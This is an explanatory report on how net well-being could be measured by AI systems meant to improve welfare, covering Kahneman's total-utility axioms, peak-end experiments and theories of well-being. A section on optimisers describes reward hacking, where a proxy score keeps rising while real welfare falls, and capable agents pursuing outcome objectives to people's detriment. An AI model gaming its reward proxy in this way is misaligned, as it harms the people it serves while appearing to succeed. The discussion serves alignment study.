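# Measuring net well-being for AI systems meant to improve human welfare

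## What an AI would have to measure to improve human welfare

Well-being, or welfare, is how well a person's life goes for that person. Philosophers use the word for whatever is good for someone in itself. Wealth does not qualify, for example, because it is valuable only as a means to something else (Happier Lives Institute, *The philosophy of wellbeing*, 2025). Net well-being is the good in a life minus the bad, and it can be negative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a person in terrible, unending agony, whose life is worse for them than no life at all. Psychologists, economists and philosophers disagree about how to measure well-being. AI developers face the same disagreement, because a system instructed to make people better off has to compare outcomes, and it can do so only by some quantity it can estimate. More than a billion people a month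 use stand-alone AI systems, according to *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), which proposes making human flourishing a technical goal of AI research.

Suppose an AI system advises a doctor during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. The examination is over, the patient is awake, and the doctor can either withdraw the instrument at once or leave its tip resting in the rectum for up to three more minutes. The extra time is uncomfortable, but for many patients it hurts less than what came before. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, compared the two endings in a randomised trial of 682 patients. Those with the longer ending reported less pain in the final three minutes (1.7 against 2.5 on a ten-point scale) and afterwards rated the discomfort of the whole procedure lower (4.4 against 4.9). Pain at the beginning,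 in the middle and at the worst moment hardly differed between the groups, so the extra minutes added some mild discomfort without relieving any earlier pain.

An AI told to improve the patient's welfare should recommend withdrawing the instrument if welfare is the sum of what the patient feels during the procedure, but waiting if welfare is how the patient will look back on it. Someone who cares mainly about later health would want to know whether a better memory brings patients back for their next examination, and the trial offers only weak evidence on this. Over a median of 5.3 years, 53% of the patients with the longer ending returned, against 48% of the others, a gap that chance could easily explain. It became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for earlier colonoscopies, the reason for the examination and abnormal findings. Waiting also raises a problem of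 consent. Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, argues that telling patients about the manoeuvre might destroy its effect, while not telling them denies them a say in something most of them would think significant.

### Optimisers and proxies

An optimiser is a system that searches for the actions that score highest on a given measure. A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of what they care about. Today's chatbots are produced by a search of this kind. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, raters compare pairs of answers, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, and training pushes the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that this approach assumes whatever users prefer in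 the moment will also benefit them over time. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. Answering "They're probably just busy" once is harmless, but repeating it over weeks can delay an honest look at the situation, and ratings of single replies do not capture that harm.

A quantity can describe well-being quite accurately and still be a bad thing to maximise. The Happier Lives Institute's *The measurement of wellbeing* (2019) explains validity using bathroom scales, which are valid for measuring weight but not height. Taller people tend to weigh more, so across a population the scales still give some information about height. But trying to make children taller by maximising their weight would make them fat. Weight correlates with height when children gain weight in the ordinary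 ways, and an optimiser could find other ways to increase it.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) formalises it, with r* as what the developers really want and r̃ as the score they can compute. The proxy is misspecified if r̃ ranks outcomes differently from r*. Early in training this may not matter, because a higher r̃ usually goes with real improvement. Under heavier optimisation, the model moves into kinds of output that were scarce in the data behind r̃, where nothing constrained r̃ to track r*, and r̃ can keep rising while r* falls.

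The harm from optimising a proxy depends on the proxy's errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) considers an optimiser that keeps only the highest-scoring fraction of the options and keeps shrinking that fraction. If extremely good outcomes are more common than extreme errors, the top scorers are mostly good and the search remains useful. As extreme errors become more common, the correlation between score and goal among the top scorers falls to zero, and further search gains nothing. In the worst case the correlation turns negative and each further round of optimisation does harm. Well-being scores seem vulnerable to this because a ten out of ten on a satisfaction survey can come from someone whose life is very good or from someone under pressure to write ten.

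Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a stronger result about objectives that score only outcomes, such as a running total of human happiness, and ignore how the agent brings them about. Under the paper's conditions, a designer who wants a fixed objective of this kind to be safe with a sufficiently capable agent has to supply an impractically large amount of information about what people value. In their example, an untrained humanoid robot falls over and lies there, useless and harmless, but a superintelligent one that maximises some arbitrary function of its camera images will rearrange the world to suit that function. The danger comes from the agent's competence, and the same imperfect objective gives valuable results if that competence is limited to the right degree. The result depends heavily on the assumptions that skilled pursuit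 of an unrelated goal leaves people far worse off than random action would, and that the objective never changes. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a developer who keeps correcting the measure. A rough proxy also probably does well when the agent's options are limited, as when a hospital uses a pain score to choose between two ordinary procedures.

### The man with two toasters

*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes several meanings of "utility", starting with an imaginary patient who has profound amnesia and two toasters. The right one works normally, but the left one gives him an electric shock when he takes out the toast. He gasps and pulls back his hand, but by the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the two toasters.

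Momentary happiness is how good or bad an experience feels at the time. Kahneman's papers call it instant or moment utility, and it is lower at the left-hand toaster. Adding it up over a stretch of life gives total utility. Both are forms of experienced utility, the pleasure or pain of an outcome, which is what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham meant by "utility" in the eighteenth century. Remembered utility is a person's later judgment of how good or bad a past experience was. The patient has no such judgment of the shocks because he cannot remember them. Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, and it is equal for the two toasters. Modern economists adopted this sense of the word. The toaster example does not cover life satisfaction, a person's overall rating of their life. Researchers usually measure it with a question such as "How satisfied are you with your life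 nowadays?", answered from 0 to 10, and the patient is unlikely to give a lower rating because of shocks he has forgotten.

An AI that inferred this man's welfare from his choices or from an evening questionnaire would have no reason to repair the toaster. To detect the problem, it would have to watch his hand while he used the toaster.

The patient's amnesia makes the example clear-cut, but Kahneman and colleagues suspect that other people differ from the patient less than is usually assumed, because ordinary memory keeps the worst moment and the end of an episode and mostly drops its length. They are arguing against the two reasons economists had for giving up on experienced utility: that nobody can observe feelings, and that nobody needs to, because rational people already choose whatever will make them feel best. The toaster example is their answer to the second argument. They answer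 the first by pointing out that loudness and warmth are also private sensations, yet people's reports of them follow the physical stimulus in a regular way that is similar from one person to the next. The same is true of the pleasantness of sugar solutions and the pain of electric shocks.

AI researchers have largely sided with the economists. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) finds that most of the alignment papers in its sample use a utility-maximisation framework, and it criticises the field for eliciting preferences and treating them as people's values. In this report's terms, those preferences are decision utility. There is still a case for relying on them. Kahneman and colleagues reject the claim that people should be left alone because they know what is good for them, but they do not conclude that anyone should overrule the patient. They think the value of freedom and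 the risk that the powerful will abuse coercion are better reasons to leave people alone.

### What a hedonic balance requires

Hedonic balance is pleasant experience minus unpleasant experience over a period, weighted by intensity and duration. It is the most literal reading of "net well-being", and it can be written as

B = P − w × N

where P is the intensity of each pleasant moment multiplied by how long it lasts, summed over all such moments, N is the same sum for unpleasant moments, and w is the weight of a unit of displeasure against a unit of pleasure. An hour at +2 and twenty minutes at −5 give P = 120 and N = 100. With w = 1 the balance is +20. With w = 1.5 it is −30, and the same afternoon has gone from good to bad without any change in what the person felt. To fill in the formula for a real life, an AI would need five things.

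- A report for each moment. In the colonoscopy trial a computer prompted patients for a rating every 60 seconds. Nobody can live like that, so researchers ask people at random moments of the day (experience sampling) or have them go back over the previous day episode by episode (day reconstruction). The report also has to cover the whole feeling. Anderson and colleagues note that a woman in labour may be in great pain and extremely happy, and a pain meter would record only the pain.
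- A common scale. A 6 this morning has to mean what a 6 meant last year and, if the AI is to help more than one person, what it means for somebody else. Kahneman and colleagues are fairly confident about this for similar situations, but concede that it is likely to fail in a comparison between someone's experiences as a baby and as an adult.
- A zero. They compare feeling to temperature, where "neither hot nor cold" is a recognisable experience. A person who puts each hand in a different pail of warm water will eventually report that both hands feel alike and neutral, though the pails still differ. The stimulus that feels neutral shifts with the context, and the neutral feeling stays the same. Whether a life at that level is also neither good nor bad for the person is a separate matter.
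- A rule for adding. The formula above multiplies intensity by time and sums the results, which seems natural but depends on several axioms about how moments combine.
- A weight between pleasure and pain. A scale from extreme pleasure to extreme distress is in effect two scales joined at the neutral point, and nothing in the joining shows that a +3 makes up for a −3. Once the weight is settled, a mixed episode comes out positive only if the pleasure was more intense than the pain by a larger factor than the pain was longer. If the pain lasted four times as long, the pleasure has to be more than four times as strong.

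These requirements are hard to meet, and an error in the zero or the weight is worse than ordinary noise because it does not average out over many reports. For example, setting the zero one point too high lowers the score of every waking hour by one point.

### Four theories of what makes a life go well

A measure that met all five requirements would show how much someone's pleasure exceeds their pain, but it would show how well their life is going only if nothing else matters to well-being. The standard classification of theories of well-being is Derek Parfit's, which has three families. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* reproduces his 1984 definitions. Social scientists often work with a fourth family, life-satisfaction theories. Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, so they need to measure hedonic balance, built from reports of momentary happiness.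 Desire theorists hold that a life goes better the more it fulfils the person's desires, which favours decision utility, because choices reveal desires. On life-satisfaction theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person judges it to be going well, and the 0-to-10 question asks for that judgment directly. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people even apart from pleasure and desire, so they need an indicator for each item rather than a single rating. These indicators might follow the components of flourishing that Laukkonen and colleagues list, which include health of body and mind, close relationships, a sense of purpose, good character and life satisfaction.

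The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person any experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel, while they lay plugged in without knowing it. Most people who object to the machine think that life inside it lacks something, even though its hedonic balance could be as high as anyone wished. Another case compares eighty years of a fulfilling human life with the life of an oyster that feels very faint pleasure for as long as one likes. If value is intensity times duration, the oyster's life is better once it is long enough. Some hedonists accept this. They can also reply to Nozick that people get more pleasure when they value their activities for their own sake, so hedonism may be able to explain the intuition against the machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against dismissing hedonism after a quick run-through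 of the thought experiment, and it seems right to treat the matter as open.

Desire theories also face a problem that matters for any AI that learns from choices. Parfit imagined a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for itself every morning, with severe suffering if the desire goes unmet. Someone who takes it fulfils one more strong desire each day but is no better off. Desire theorists can respond by counting only desires about one's life as a whole, or only those a person would have if fully informed. Either change makes well-being harder to infer from observed choices, since an ordinary purchase or click expresses neither kind of desire. A working paper from the Happier Lives Institute argues that life-satisfaction theories are indistinguishable from the version of desire theory that counts desires about life as a whole, so they may not be a separate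 option. Objective lists avoid the problems raised by the machine and the drug, but they imply that certain things are good for people who neither enjoy nor want them. For an AI, that is a practical hazard as well as a philosophical one. Laukkonen and colleagues, who want AI to promote flourishing, warn against treating well-being as a single objective to maximise and would let users decide which goals the system pursues.

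Hedonic balance is the whole of well-being only if hedonism is true. On desire and objective-list theories, it can still be a large part, because people want pleasure and most lists would include it. Kahneman and colleagues likewise restrict their theory to situations in which a separate value judgment has already made experienced utility a relevant criterion.

Even people who have made that judgment often measure something else. The Happier Lives Institute defines happiness as a positive balance of enjoyment over suffering and calls experience sampling the gold standard for measuring it. Yet in 2019 it recommended life satisfaction scores as the most suitable measure available, because far more data existed on satisfaction. A life-satisfaction question takes about 30 seconds to answer, while a day reconstruction, another way to measure feelings, takes about 40 minutes. The two kinds of score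 correlate, but not perfectly. For instance, satisfaction rises with education and momentary feeling does not. The Institute did not know how often the choice of measure would change which projects ranked highest.

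## Adding up moments: the theory of total utility

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a "hedonimeter", a machine that would continuously record how much pleasure a person was feeling. It would plot the feeling as a curve over time, with a line marking zero. Edgeworth took the quantity of happiness between two moments to be the area between the curve and that line. Any area below the line, where the person is in pain, has to count as negative.

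Edgeworth based this on the principle that every just-noticeable increase in pleasure has the same value, and did not expect anyone to prove it. Kahneman and colleagues, who quote the passage in *Back to Bentham?*, derive the area from a few simpler principles about how periods of experience compare. A reader who doubts that happiness adds up can then look for the principle to reject. Kahneman and colleagues suggest using total utility as a standard for judging whether people evaluate their own past correctly, much as grammar is a standard for speech, and as the quantity that a benevolent planner would maximise. An AI instructed to make people better off is in roughly that planner's position.

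### From four axioms to a sum

The theory ranks utility profiles. A profile f gives a level of momentary happiness f(t) for each time t from 0 up to some duration. Levels can be positive or negative, and 0 is neutral. The notation f & g means profile f followed immediately by g, f ≽ g means f has at least as much total utility as g, and f ~ g means they have the same amount. Two colonoscopies on different days form a single profile, with the second record joined to the end of the first.

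- Axiom 1: neutral stretches add nothing. If n stays at 0 throughout, then f & n ~ f. An extra hour of feeling neither good nor bad leaves a day's total utility where it was.
- Axiom 2: more momentary happiness never hurts. If f and g last equally long and f(t) ≥ g(t) at every t, then f ≽ g.
- Axiom 3: better parts make a better whole. If f ≽ g, then f & h ≽ g & h and h & f ≽ h & g for any profile h, and a strict improvement in the part is a strict improvement in the whole. A morning that feels better taken alone makes for a better day, whatever the person feels in the afternoon. Economists call this property separability.
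- Axiom 4: cardinality. If f ≽ g, the ranking stays the same after f rises by some constant over a period and g rises by the same constant over an equally long period. One point then counts equally whether it lifts someone from −6 to −5 or from +2 to +3.

The proofs also need the ranking to be complete and consistent, with no sudden jumps when a profile changes very slightly.

Theorem 1 uses only the first three axioms. They hold if and only if there is a function v, which never decreases and has v(0) = 0, such that profiles rank by

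U(f) = ∫ v(f(t)) dt

The function v converts each reported level into an amount that can be added up, and the integral adds those amounts over time. A full ranking of profiles determines v except for its unit, just as a length can be given in feet or metres. Axioms 1 to 3 by themselves don't determine the shape of v.

Theorem 2 adds cardinality. Axioms 1, 2 and 4 hold if and only if profiles rank by

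U(f) = ∫ f(t) dt

which is Edgeworth's area. The list omits Axiom 3 because the proof can recover what it needs of it from the others. The reason v disappears is easy to see. Take a day with level x in the first half and 0 in the second, and raise either the second half or the first half by e. Both versions started from the same day, so by Axiom 4 they must still tie, which means v(x) + v(e) = v(x + e). The only functions that satisfy this for every x and e without ever decreasing are straight lines through zero, so adding up v and adding up the raw reports give the same ranking.

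Both theorems imply that the order of events doesn't affect total utility, although no axiom states this directly. In the proof, Kahneman and colleagues divide the available time into equal intervals and use separability to write the value of a profile as a sum with one term per interval. With separability alone, an hour at +3 could still be worth more in the evening than in the morning, but Axiom 1 rules this out. Adding two neutral hours before or after an hour at +3 doesn't change the value, so the position of the hour makes no difference. Total utility therefore depends only on how much time the person spends at each level.

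Axioms 1 and 2 alone also imply that adding a stretch that lies entirely below zero can never raise total utility. Replacing the unpleasant stretch with a neutral one of equal length gives a profile that is at least as good, by Axiom 2, and worth the same as the original without any extension, by Axiom 1. The result holds for every possible v, so it doesn't depend on how bad one pain is compared with another. Three more uncomfortable minutes cannot improve an otherwise identical examination. Kahneman and colleagues therefore treat the colonoscopy patients' better memories of the longer version as errors, along with similar results from their experiments on cold water and loud noise.

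### A day whose sign flips

The examination is an easy case because one version is the other plus some extra discomfort. Most choices mix gains and losses. For example, someone might spend a day of 16 waking hours with ten hours at +2, four at 0 and two at −6.

| Hours | Reported level | Plain sum | Negative values count double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +2 | +20 | +20 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −6 | −12 | −24 |
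| 16 | Whole day | +8 | −4 |

The right-hand column uses v(x) = x for levels of zero or more and v(x) = 2x for levels below zero. This v never decreases and has v(0) = 0, so it meets every condition of Theorem 1. It also leaves the ranking of moments unchanged: −6 is still worse than 0, and 0 is still worse than +2. An AI that knew only how the moments ranked and where zero was could not tell whether the day was good or bad on balance.

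The earlier formula for hedonic balance, B = P − w × N, gives one family of such functions. For this day, B = 20 − 12w, so the day is bad on balance when w exceeds 5/3. Theorem 1 also allows functions in which severe pain counts for more per point than mild pain.

The uncertainty also affects choices between days. Sixteen hours at a steady +0.25 total +4 in both columns. The mixed day is better than this uneventful one on the plain sum, but worse in the other column. An AI planning somebody's Saturday would therefore give opposite advice from the same reports, depending on which total it used.

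If Axiom 4 holds for people's raw reports, the plain sum is correct and the day scores +8. But applying the axiom to raw reports requires a strong assumption about how people use numbers. Someone who writes −6 may use larger steps near the bottom of the scale than near the top. Kahneman and colleagues introduce cardinality as a simplification, and their main theorem does not assume it.

One way to find v is to trade intensity against duration. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, a critical review of the axioms, gives the example of a planner who judges one minute at −5 to be as bad as two minutes at −3. For that planner, v(−5) is twice v(−3), although 5 is less than twice 3. The same method can compare positive and negative moments. Suppose it takes k hours at +2 to make up for one hour at −6. The day is then worth (10 − 2k) × v(2), which is positive if k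 is 3, zero if k is 5 and negative if k is 6. The theorem does not specify whose judgment should determine k, which is a separate question from the evidence on how people weigh pain against pleasure. The person in pain, the same person a week later and an outside planner could all give different answers.

A misplaced zero can do as much damage. Moving it up by one point lowers the plain total of the 16-hour day from +8 to −8. If an AI compares two 16-hour days, both plain totals fall by 16 and their ranking stays the same. But the error doesn't cancel when the AI compares a longer life with a shorter one, because it adds up over more hours in the longer life. Kahneman and colleagues point out that Axiom 1 matters most in these comparisons.

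Survey researchers have a related problem, because stretching or squeezing the answer scale could reverse their estimates of what raises or lowers reported well-being. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) replicated such estimates and tested how easily they reverse. If any order-preserving change to the scale is allowed, about 60% can switch sign. With only the moderate distortions that fit how people actually use scales, reversals are much rarer, and they almost disappear among estimates significant at the 5% level. This supports using surveys to learn whether something makes people happier. It does not help much with the 16-hour day, because totaling the day requires a zero point and a rate of exchange between pleasure and pain, while estimating a difference between groups requires neither.

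### When one moment changes another

Kahneman and colleagues apply separability (Axiom 3) to feelings, not activities. They give an apparent counterexample in which whether a strenuous walk or a book makes for the better afternoon depends on whether the person spent the morning playing tennis or working at a computer. A walk after tennis feels worse than a walk after desk work, so the afternoon's reports will be lower. Kahneman and colleagues therefore require each momentary report to include every effect of what came before and of what the person expects to come next.

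Mitrouchev thinks the theory is most vulnerable where it holds that the order of moments makes no difference. He imagines John, who plays football and then has a beer. The football rates 6, because he is looking forward to the beer, and the beer rates 7, because he has earned it, for a total of 13. If he has the beer first, it rates only 5, and running on a full stomach rates −3, for a total of 2.

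The example seems compatible with the theory, however, because total utility also favours football first, by 11 points. A counterexample would need a person for whom a 6 followed by a 7 was worth more, or less, than a 7 followed by a 6. Mitrouchev's objection is more convincing as a warning about prediction, since how an event feels depends on when it happens. An AI that stored "beer: +7" and inserted it into any gap in John's day would often be wrong. It would need to predict the entire curve for each plan.

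Kahneman later tried to isolate the point with a thought experiment that Mitrouchev discusses. Someone unexpectedly wins $500 and $10,000 in quick succession, then dies or loses all memory. It is better to win the smaller prize first, because $500 is a disappointment after $10,000. Now suppose we know only that a person had two pleasures just before dying, one much greater than the other. Kahneman saw no compelling reason to care which came first. Mitrouchev doubts that the death adds anything to the argument, but it does rule out later effects. A survivor who ended on the greater pleasure might stay cheerful for longer, and those extra hours would also count. Mitrouchev would restrict separability to episodes far enough apart in time not to influence each other. That restriction is sensible for scoring activities one by one, but it seems unnecessary for scoring feelings.

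Anticipation and memory also count as experiences, entered in the sum at the times they are felt. Suppose a dental appointment means 20 minutes at −5, or −100 point-minutes, and the patient also dreads it for ten minutes a day at −3 over the six days before. The dread adds −180, so most of the harm happens before the appointment. Memory can also add pleasure. One of Kahneman and colleagues' examples of an extended outcome is a Kenyan safari together with the slide shows and storytelling that follow it. The sum includes the pleasure of telling the stories, because the traveller feels it at the time, but excludes remembered utility, the later judgment of how good the safari was.

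This complicates the verdict on the colonoscopy. Three extra minutes at the trial's average of 1.7 points add about 5 point-minutes of discomfort. If a better memory made a patient feel half a point less bad whenever the examination came to mind, a little over ten minutes of such thoughts would offset that discomfort. The corollary about unpleasant additions does not rule this out, because it assumes everything else stays the same. An AI that added up feelings over a year could then recommend the longer ending. The trial's results do not establish whether patients think about the examination that much.

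To judge one option better from a single episode, an evaluator has to assume that the episode would contribute the same amount to any life containing it. Painful medical examinations do not meet that condition, and it is hard to think of anything that clearly does. A longer window captures more of the consequences, but some still fall outside it unless it covers a whole life. Edgeworth accepted this and wanted the integration to run from the present into the infinite future. If no shorter window is enough, there may be few or no practical cases in which anyone can confidently say that a person chose the worse experience.

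This objection does not refute the theorem, which ranks complete records of any length within a lifetime. But applying the theorem then requires forecasting. This seems a minor problem when an AI chooses between two remedies for one evening's headache, because the after-effects are probably small and similar. It is a serious problem when the AI advises someone on whether to change careers, because most of the relevant feelings would occur years outside any period that someone could record.

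### Early pain and late pain

Total utility gives an hour at +3 the same value whenever it occurs. In the formal version, utility profiles record elapsed time rather than dates. Many economists think it is rational to discount the future, and Kahneman and colleagues attribute this view to the profession's focus on decisions. People make decisions at a particular date, and outcomes close to that date look larger. Someone evaluating total utility looks at the whole record at once, so no moment is nearer than another.

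The difference matters when pleasure comes first and discomfort comes later. Suppose an evening of heavy drinking gives three hours at +4 and then eight hours at −2 the next day. The sum is 12 − 16 = −4. Someone who discounts the following day by 30% gets 12 − 11.2 = +0.8 and so chooses to drink.

Mitrouchev objects that people may have personal reasons to weight parts of the day differently. He describes a man whose mornings, when he gets up for work, rate −2, and whose evenings, when he plays with his cat, rate 7. The man may care more about the evening than the ratings show. Mitrouchev contrasts this with Derek Parfit's example of someone who cares about future pain in the ordinary way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. This person would choose agony next Tuesday over a much milder pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought the choice irrational because the fact that a pain falls on a Tuesday is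 no reason to mind it less, and he thought the same of caring half as much about any pain more than a year away. Mitrouchev is not convinced that people always need a reason for such preferences.

The case of the cat seems to depend on whether the man feels the extra importance. If the evening feels better than a 7, the report is too low and a better scale would correct it. If it matters more to him without feeling any better, he is expressing a desire about how his life should go, which may be important to his welfare but is not experienced utility.

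### Lives that improve and lives that decline

Time neutrality implies that the order of good and bad periods doesn't affect how good a whole life is. *Well-Being and Time* (Velleman, 1991) compares two lives. One starts with deprivation and a troubled youth and ends with success and a peaceful retirement. The other starts blissfully and slides into misery. Each moment in one life matches a moment in the other at which the person is equally well off, so the sums are equal and, on an additive theory, the lives are equally good. Velleman expects most people to prefer the life that improves. Dorsey (2015) calls this the shape-of-a-life hypothesis and notes that many philosophers treat it as decisive evidence against both addition and time neutrality.

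A defender of addition may suspect that people who prefer the rising life are imagining its good years as better than the other life's good years. Velleman replies that these people would instead explain their preference by saying that a life that gets better is better, other things being equal. He also argues that if welfare added up, an unhappy childhood would permanently lower how good a life could be. On a scale from −10 to +10, fifteen years at −5 reduce the highest possible total for an eighty-year life from 800 to 575. Velleman thinks it absurd that a person's early years should set such a limit. This argument seems weaker than the comparison of the two lives, since one could reply that the child did lose something, which later happiness can outweigh but not undo.

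A more sceptical explanation is that the preference for lives with happy endings could be a larger-scale version of the distortion that leads people to judge a medical procedure largely by how it ends. This explanation does not cover a pair of lives that Velleman describes. In one, ten troubled years of marriage end in divorce, followed at once by a happy second marriage. In the other, the first marriage becomes happy after ten equally troubled years. At every moment, the person is equally well off in both lives, and both end well. Velleman still thinks the second life can be better, because the bad years became the foundation of something and were not simply wasted.

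Velleman denies that happiness counts for more just because it comes late. He suspects that a politician choosing blindly between ten years of success in his thirties and ten in his fifties would be indifferent. The politician would care whether the success rewarded a long struggle or preceded a collapse, and winning an election would mean something different from winning the lottery and retiring. This objection is harder to accommodate than a simple preference for late happiness. Giving later years extra weight would break Axiom 1, because adding twenty neutral years before a happy decade would make the decade more valuable, but a formula could still calculate a life's value from its record of feeling. Velleman rejects the assumption behind all the axioms that two lives with the same record of feeling have the same value. If he is right, no function of the hedonimeter's curve gives the value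 of a life, and an AI would also need the person's biography.

Kahneman and colleagues answer that reports must already contain all such effects, which only partly meets the objection. Their answer works whenever a hard-won success feels better than an easy one, because the reports will then differ. But Velleman stipulates that the reports in his examples are the same. Richard Kraut, in a chapter also called *Well-Being and Time*, takes a firmer position. He argues that narrative should affect our assessment of a life only when it affects the person's experience, and that no period of life inherently counts for less than another. On his view, the two marriages are equally good.

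Hersch and Weltman (2022), in *A new well-being atomism*, defend addition differently. They still take the value of a life to be the sum of the values of its moments, but they give each moment's value three parts: the well-being enjoyed just then, a retrospective part that depends on what has already happened, and an expectational part that depends on what the person expects or could expect. They consider a scientist who is numb with surprise when she wins a Nobel Prize and rarely thinks about it afterwards. The prize seems to improve her life by more than the little pleasure it gives her. Hersch and Weltman can attribute the difference to the moments after she wins, which are better because of the years of work behind them, whether or not she is thinking about that work.

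Hersch and Weltman still add up moments, but the value of each moment can now include retrospective and expectational parts. They allow a hedonist to leave these parts empty, which restores the plain theory. Everyone else has to add a value that the scientist may not feel and so cannot report when a researcher's pager goes off. Kahneman and colleagues also count the past's effects on the present moment, but only those that change how the moment feels, so its value can still be measured. Hersch and Weltman drop that restriction to accommodate Velleman's intuition. As a result, an AI could record every feeling in the scientist's life without error and still lack some of the values it needs to add.

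### What the theorem leaves open

The theorems have limited power to persuade because they are "if and only if" statements. Given the technical conditions, accepting Axioms 1 to 3 is the same as accepting that some v adds up over time. Someone who thinks the happily reformed marriage makes for the better life has no reason to change their mind on seeing the proof. The proof is useful because it locates the disagreement and shows which conclusions hold with fewer assumptions, such as the rule that an unpleasant addition never helps.

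The theorems also concern a single person's experience. To add one person's +2 to another's −6, an AI that serves a family or a city has to assume that their ratings are comparable. Mitrouchev notes that Kahneman stated a restricted form of this assumption in a 2000 paper. He assumed that numerical differences are comparable across people undergoing the same thing, such as a colonoscopy, but that only rankings are comparable across people in different situations.

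Above all, the theorem helps only someone who has already made the separate value judgment that happiness is what to add. Kahneman eventually changed his own judgment. In a 2018 newspaper interview that Mitrouchev quotes, he said he had gradually become convinced that people do not want to be happy in the sense he had spent years learning to measure. He now thought they cared much more about being satisfied with their lives, which came from what they remembered and the story they told about it.

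## Experiments on how people remember pleasure and pain

In Kahneman's later view, memory is central to what people want, so it matters how closely people's memories match what they felt. In the early 1990s, he and several collaborators began testing this by recording people's feelings during an episode and asking them for an overall judgment afterwards. If people judged an experience by adding up how they felt at each moment, remembered utility would match total utility, and an AI could learn how good or bad the experience had been by asking about it later.

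### Thirty more seconds in cold water

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues had 32 male students put a hand in cold water twice. In the short trial, the student held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while hidden pumps slowly warmed the water to about 15°C. Half the students did the long trial first. During both trials, each student adjusted a dial to show his discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. Most students found the warmer water less painful, but still unpleasant.

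The students expected a third trial, and the experimenter let them choose which of the first two to repeat. Twenty-two of the 32 (69%) chose the long one. The long trial contained everything in the short trial plus half a minute of further discomfort, so choosing it did not minimise pain. The preference came mainly from students who had felt the improvement. Of the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 chose the long trial, compared with five of the 11 who felt little or no improvement.

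Kahneman and colleagues explain the choices by the peak-end rule, which says that the remembered utility of an experience is close to the average of its utility at the most intense moment and at the end. Among the 21 students who felt the improvement, discomfort averaged 8.5 at 60 seconds and 4.4 at 90 seconds. The table is based on the assumptions that the 60-second mark was the worst moment of both trials and that discomfort then fell steadily.

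| | Short trial | Long trial |
|---|---|---|
| Worst moment | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Final moment | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| Peak-end score | 8.5 | 6.45 |
| Discomfort after the first minute | 0 | 194 point-seconds |

The long trial's peak-end score is 24% lower, although its total discomfort is higher. The first minute contributed at most 60 × 8.5 = 510 point-seconds, so the extra half-minute raised the total by at least 38%. The rule also fits the 11 students who felt little change. Their worst and final moments were about equally bad in both trials, so the rule implies no clear preference, and they split six to five.

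Duration neglect means that the length of an experience has little effect on how people remember it. Forgetting does not fully explain it here. Seventeen students correctly said that the long trial had lasted longer, nine saw no difference and six thought it had been shorter. These answers correlated only .16 with the students' choices, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. After comparing the lengths, one student muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense." Choices correlated .80 with judgments of which trial had caused more discomfort overall, and most students got that comparison wrong.

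Other explanations fit less well. The students did not seem to enjoy enduring more, since they all pulled their hands out as soon as they could, and their relief was stronger after the short trial. The dial might have drawn attention to the worst and last moments, so the researchers repeated the experiment without it. Twenty-four of 37 new students (65%) still chose the long trial.

### Film clips, noises and medical examinations

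Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, showed 32 students short, plotless film clips. Some were pleasant, such as penguins diving off a glacier, and others were disturbing, such as an amputation. Each clip had a short version and one about three times as long, and each student saw only one version. Students moved a slider to show how they felt while watching and rated the whole clip immediately afterwards. The sum of the peak and end ratings correlated .78 with the overall rating for pleasant clips and .69 for unpleasant ones. Length correlated .13 and .25 with the overall rating, and both correlations fell to roughly zero once the researchers took the peak and end into account.

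Viewers rated a clip of a puppy playing with a flower slightly lower overall when it lasted 100 seconds than when it lasted 33, although their feelings stayed positive until almost the end. Unpleasant clips also got worse ratings when they were longer, apparently because people found them harder to watch as they went on. In a second experiment, 96 students ranked the clips for use in a future videotape. Students who ranked the unpleasant clips from memory placed the longer versions about half a rank lower, so Kahneman and colleagues overstated the result when they later wrote in *Back to Bentham?* that length had no effect on these rankings.

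*Back to Bentham?* also describes an experiment with unpleasant sounds. Listeners heard ten seconds of noise at 78 decibels, and the same ten seconds followed by four more seconds at 66 decibels, then chose which to hear again. They tended to choose the longer noise. This pattern did not change over ten decisions, five of which were between a longer noise and a shorter one.

Before the randomised trial of colonoscopy, Redelmeier and Kahneman studied patients in a Toronto hospital who rated their pain every minute during the examination. The examinations lasted 23 minutes on average, and some took more than an hour. The average of the worst and final ratings correlated .67 with patients' later ratings of the total pain, while the length of the examination correlated only .03. This comparison slightly favours the pain ratings, because a patient who tends to use high numbers will give high ratings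 both during the examination and afterwards, but this habit doesn't affect the measured length. However, for 53 patients an observer estimated the pain instead, and the average of the observer's worst and final estimates correlated .71 with the patients' own later ratings.

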